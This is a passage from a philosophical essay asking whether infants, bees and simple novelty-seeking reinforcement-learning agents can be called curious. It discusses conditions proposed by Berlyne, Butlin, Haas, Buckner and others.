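Four further conditions might provide one. The table gives a verdict on each for infants, bees and the two novelty-bonus agents.

| Condition | Infants | Bees | Reward-bonus agent | Choice-bonus agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is about a particular topic | Yes | Probably | No | Barely |
| Learning satisfies it | Mostly | Unclear | No | Only if a visit counts as learning |
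| The creature can weigh it against other motives | Probably | Unclear | Only as one habit against another | Yes |
| It can recruit new means | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in a larger maze | No |

Curiosity is normally about something, and both the desire-to-know view and the questioning view reflect this by making a question part of its content. But Berlyne distinguished *specific* curiosity, which seeks a particular piece of information, from *diversive* curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation such as bored people have. Kidd and Hayden's example of diversive curiosity is a rat that prefers the unfamiliar parts of a maze. Requiring a topic would exclude that rat, so the condition makes sense for curiosity *about* something but not for curiosity in general. Infants can meet the condition, since what they did with a surprising toy depended on how it had surprised them. A lost bee loops around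 until it sees the hive and then flies straight home, so it also seems to be looking for something in particular. The choice-bonus agent barely meets the condition, because it computes a separate bonus for each arm.

The requirement that learning satisfies the state has a better claim to apply to all curiosity, because it separates curiosity from restlessness. But it cannot mean that every bit of learning reduces curiosity. Loewenstein thought that a little information works like a first taste of food, increasing curiosity until the person has learned enough. Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer, and least curious when they had no idea or were certain. The choice-bonus agent follows a simpler pattern, since each visit lowers its bonus whether or not the agent learns anything. The lost bee finds the hive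 and learns its location at the same moment, so it is hard to tell which of these satisfies the bee.

If satisfaction has to be an experience, both agents have a further problem. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers a simple neural network in model-free training. The reward changes the network's connections afterwards but does not affect how the network processes the input that led to it. Similarly, a novelty reward in the two-arm maze only changes a number in a table.

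A motive, unlike a reflex, is weighed against alternatives. In *Reinforcement learning*, Julia Haas describes chickens that keep pecking at a feeder for hundreds of trials although it gives them no seeds. She contrasts such fixed responses with choices in which the brain assigns each alternative a value, a "common currency" for things that are otherwise hard to compare. Requiring this weighing is principled, but hunger meets the requirement too, and so does the worm, whose search balances expected food against information. The reward-bonus agent meets it only in a limited sense. It doesn't record whether an arm's value of 0.50 came from novelty or from food, so it cannot weigh one against the other.

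Learning new ways to find things out is better treated as evidence of curiosity than as a requirement for it. A creature that wants something will often try another way of getting it when the first way fails. The toddlers who learned to turn to a parent when they forgot where a toy was had gained a new way of finding out. Of the two agents, only the reward-bonus agent can learn a new way of exploring. But a newborn can do little except look, and it would be odd if it couldn't be curious until it had better control of its hands.

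A creature shows that it has a motive by weighing one goal against another and finding new ways to reach its goals. If the motive is about a particular topic and is satisfied by learning, that helps to show that it is curiosity. The thermostat with a timer has nothing to weigh and never finds a new way to measure, so it has no motive. In a larger maze with other rewards, the surprise-driven program clearly fails only the condition about topics, because it returns to wherever it made errors before instead of seeking out a particular thing it does not know.

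### Who would a high bar leave out?

In 1903, the psychologists G. Stanley Hall and Theodate Smith published results from questionnaires and child biographies they had collected from mothers. According to Kidd and Hayden, Hall and Smith described a progression from "passive staring" in the second week of life to "curiosity proper" at around the fifth month. Hardly anyone would credit a five-month-old with a concept of knowledge, so on the demanding reading of the desire-to-know view, the mothers must have been describing something other than curiosity.

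The demanding reading may also exclude much adult curiosity. Someone who reads the back of a cereal packet or glances into a lit window has the concept of knowledge, but she need not be using it. If asked, she might say she wanted to know what was there. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, gives reasons to distrust such explanations. In one kind of experiment, people choose between two options, and the experimenter then distracts them and hands them the one they rejected. Most readily explain why they chose it. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected will obey an instruction to walk that only the right hemisphere has seen. When asked why they got up, they invent a reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen.

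A defender of the demanding reading can reply that the woman's desire to know is unconscious. This is possible, but then what she says about her reasons is no longer good evidence for that desire. And her reading a cereal packet is no better evidence of a thought about knowledge than a cat's sniffing a box.

Buckner, whose main concern is comparisons between people and machines, coined the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of measuring other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. For example, researchers have compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind a plastic screen. He also warns against asking whether a machine has "real" or "genuine" learning, because critics can change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The same warning applies to "real curiosity" unless whoever uses the phrase says what it requires.

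Buckner gives the example of *Fallout 4*, a video game whose players discovered that building copper statues of a baseball player earned them a few experience points. Some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of them. He says we conclude from this that the game was badly designed, not that the players misunderstood what they were doing. An agent that gets stuck watching random television channels might likewise be curious, but in an environment that exploits its curiosity.

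Buckner is only defending deep neural networks against four specific criticisms, and he says he is not trying to establish that they are deeply similar to human minds. Someone who applies equal standards could also conclude that neither the cereal reader nor the machine is curious. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which applies his point to language models, agrees that fighting one bias with another does not make anyone impartial. Buckner's argument counts against a condition that people often fail to meet themselves, but not against requiring that curiosity have a topic or be satisfied by learning, conditions that ordinary human curiosity usually meets.

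### Does a reinforcement learner want anything?

All of this assumes that a learning program can have attitudes, such as wanting or wondering. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) addresses the more basic question of when a system performs actions at all. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent has to *learn* to respond selectively to its surroundings. This excludes thermostats, but it counts a program that has learned to label photographs of pandas as an agent. Such a program pursues no goal, since the label it gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

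Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to produce its outputs because they contribute to later reward, for instance by leading to a state where more reward is available. Q-learning does this when it passes value back from the end of a corridor to the turn that leads there. But Butlin says that systems for "bandit" problems, in which each choice brings a reward and leaves the situation unchanged, are generally not agents. The two-arm maze is a bandit problem, so by his standard neither program in it is an agent.

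In a maze with corridors, the reward-bonus agent would meet Butlin's standard for action, because it learns to make one move to get a later novelty reward. The choice-bonus agent could learn to act for outside reward, but its exploratory moves would probably not count as actions, because they come from a fixed formula rather than from what it has learned about where they lead. The reward-bonus agent therefore has the better claim to act in pursuit of novelty, even though the choice-bonus agent has the better claim to an ignorance signal.

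Butlin points out that even a full agent in this minimal sense need not have a goal in mind. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something like acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, requiring the ability to model what one's actions would lead to. A model-free learner would seem to fail this standard however much it explored.

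Whether the agents want anything also depends on what wanting is. Haas describes an action-based theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. On that theory, the choice-bonus agent would want to enter B after one visit to A. Haas proposes instead that an organism wants something if its brain assigns reward or expected value to it, even if the organism is unaware of this. If this second theory also applies to programs, the reward-bonus agent wants to enter A, to which it has assigned a value of 0.50. The choice-bonus agent assigns a value of 0 to both arms, and its bonus is neither a reward nor an expectation of reward, so strictly it wants nothing, even though it goes to B as reliably as an agent that wants to.

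The agents have no desire to *know* on either theory. On Haas's theory, such a desire would require assigning reward or expected value to coming to know something, but the reward-bonus agent's formula assigns reward to rare visits. Haas suggests that philosophers might eventually replace talk of desire with talk of reward and expected value. The question about curiosity would then be easier to test, because a researcher could check what a system assigns reward to.

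Curiosity may not be a desire in animals either. According to a summary on the philosophy website PhilPeople, Butlin has a theory on which hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. If curiosity resembles hunger as closely as Kidd and Hayden's phrase "drive state for information" implies, it might also be a drive. In a talk on conscious experience, Butlin also compares the action values in a neural-network Q-learner to "feelings of motivation". These sound more like the urges of the motoric theory than like a desire for knowledge.

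### Are there two kinds of curiosity?

One could try to settle the dispute by setting a low bar for one kind of curiosity and a high bar for another. Berlyne's 1954 distinction between perceptual curiosity, which seeks stimulation, and epistemic curiosity, which seeks knowledge, could supply the two kinds. William James had earlier described how a child's attraction to whatever is bright or startling develops into a "higher, more intellectual form" of curiosity. Inan similarly suggests that animals and infants may have "proto-curiosity".

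The proposal would protect the demanding reading from the argument from metacognition. If infants have only perceptual curiosity, their lack of a concept of knowledge doesn't show that epistemic curiosity is possible without one. But the demanding reading would then describe only one kind of curiosity, and it would not explain why both kinds count as curiosity.

Nagel suspects that Berlyne's conclusion about animals came from his definitions. Berlyne defined knowledge as "information stored in the form of ideational structures", which a rat is unlikely to seek. If a rat can know its way around a maze, its perceptual curiosity may aim at knowledge too. Particular cases are also hard to classify. A person who looks into a strange box might be seeking a new sight or knowledge of what is inside. To decide, we would need to know whether her motivation represents knowledge, which is what the two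 sides disagree about.

The distinction doesn't settle the complaint about simple machines either. The choice bonus draws an agent towards unfamiliar options and weakens with exposure, much as perceptual curiosity does. But anyone who finds it absurd to call the agent curious will find it just as absurd to call it perceptually curious.

As it stands, the proposal mostly restates the dispute. It would do more if experiments showed that the two kinds of curiosity work differently. There is some evidence that they are alike. Nagel points out that adults' curiosity about trivia and infants' attention to moving displays both peak at a middle level of certainty, though different mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would give people a choice of trivia questions and unfamiliar gadgets while they did a mindreading task that interferes with people's reports of their own confidence.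 If the task reduced their interest in the trivia much more than in the gadgets, that would be a reason to think that only epistemic curiosity depends on thinking about what one knows.
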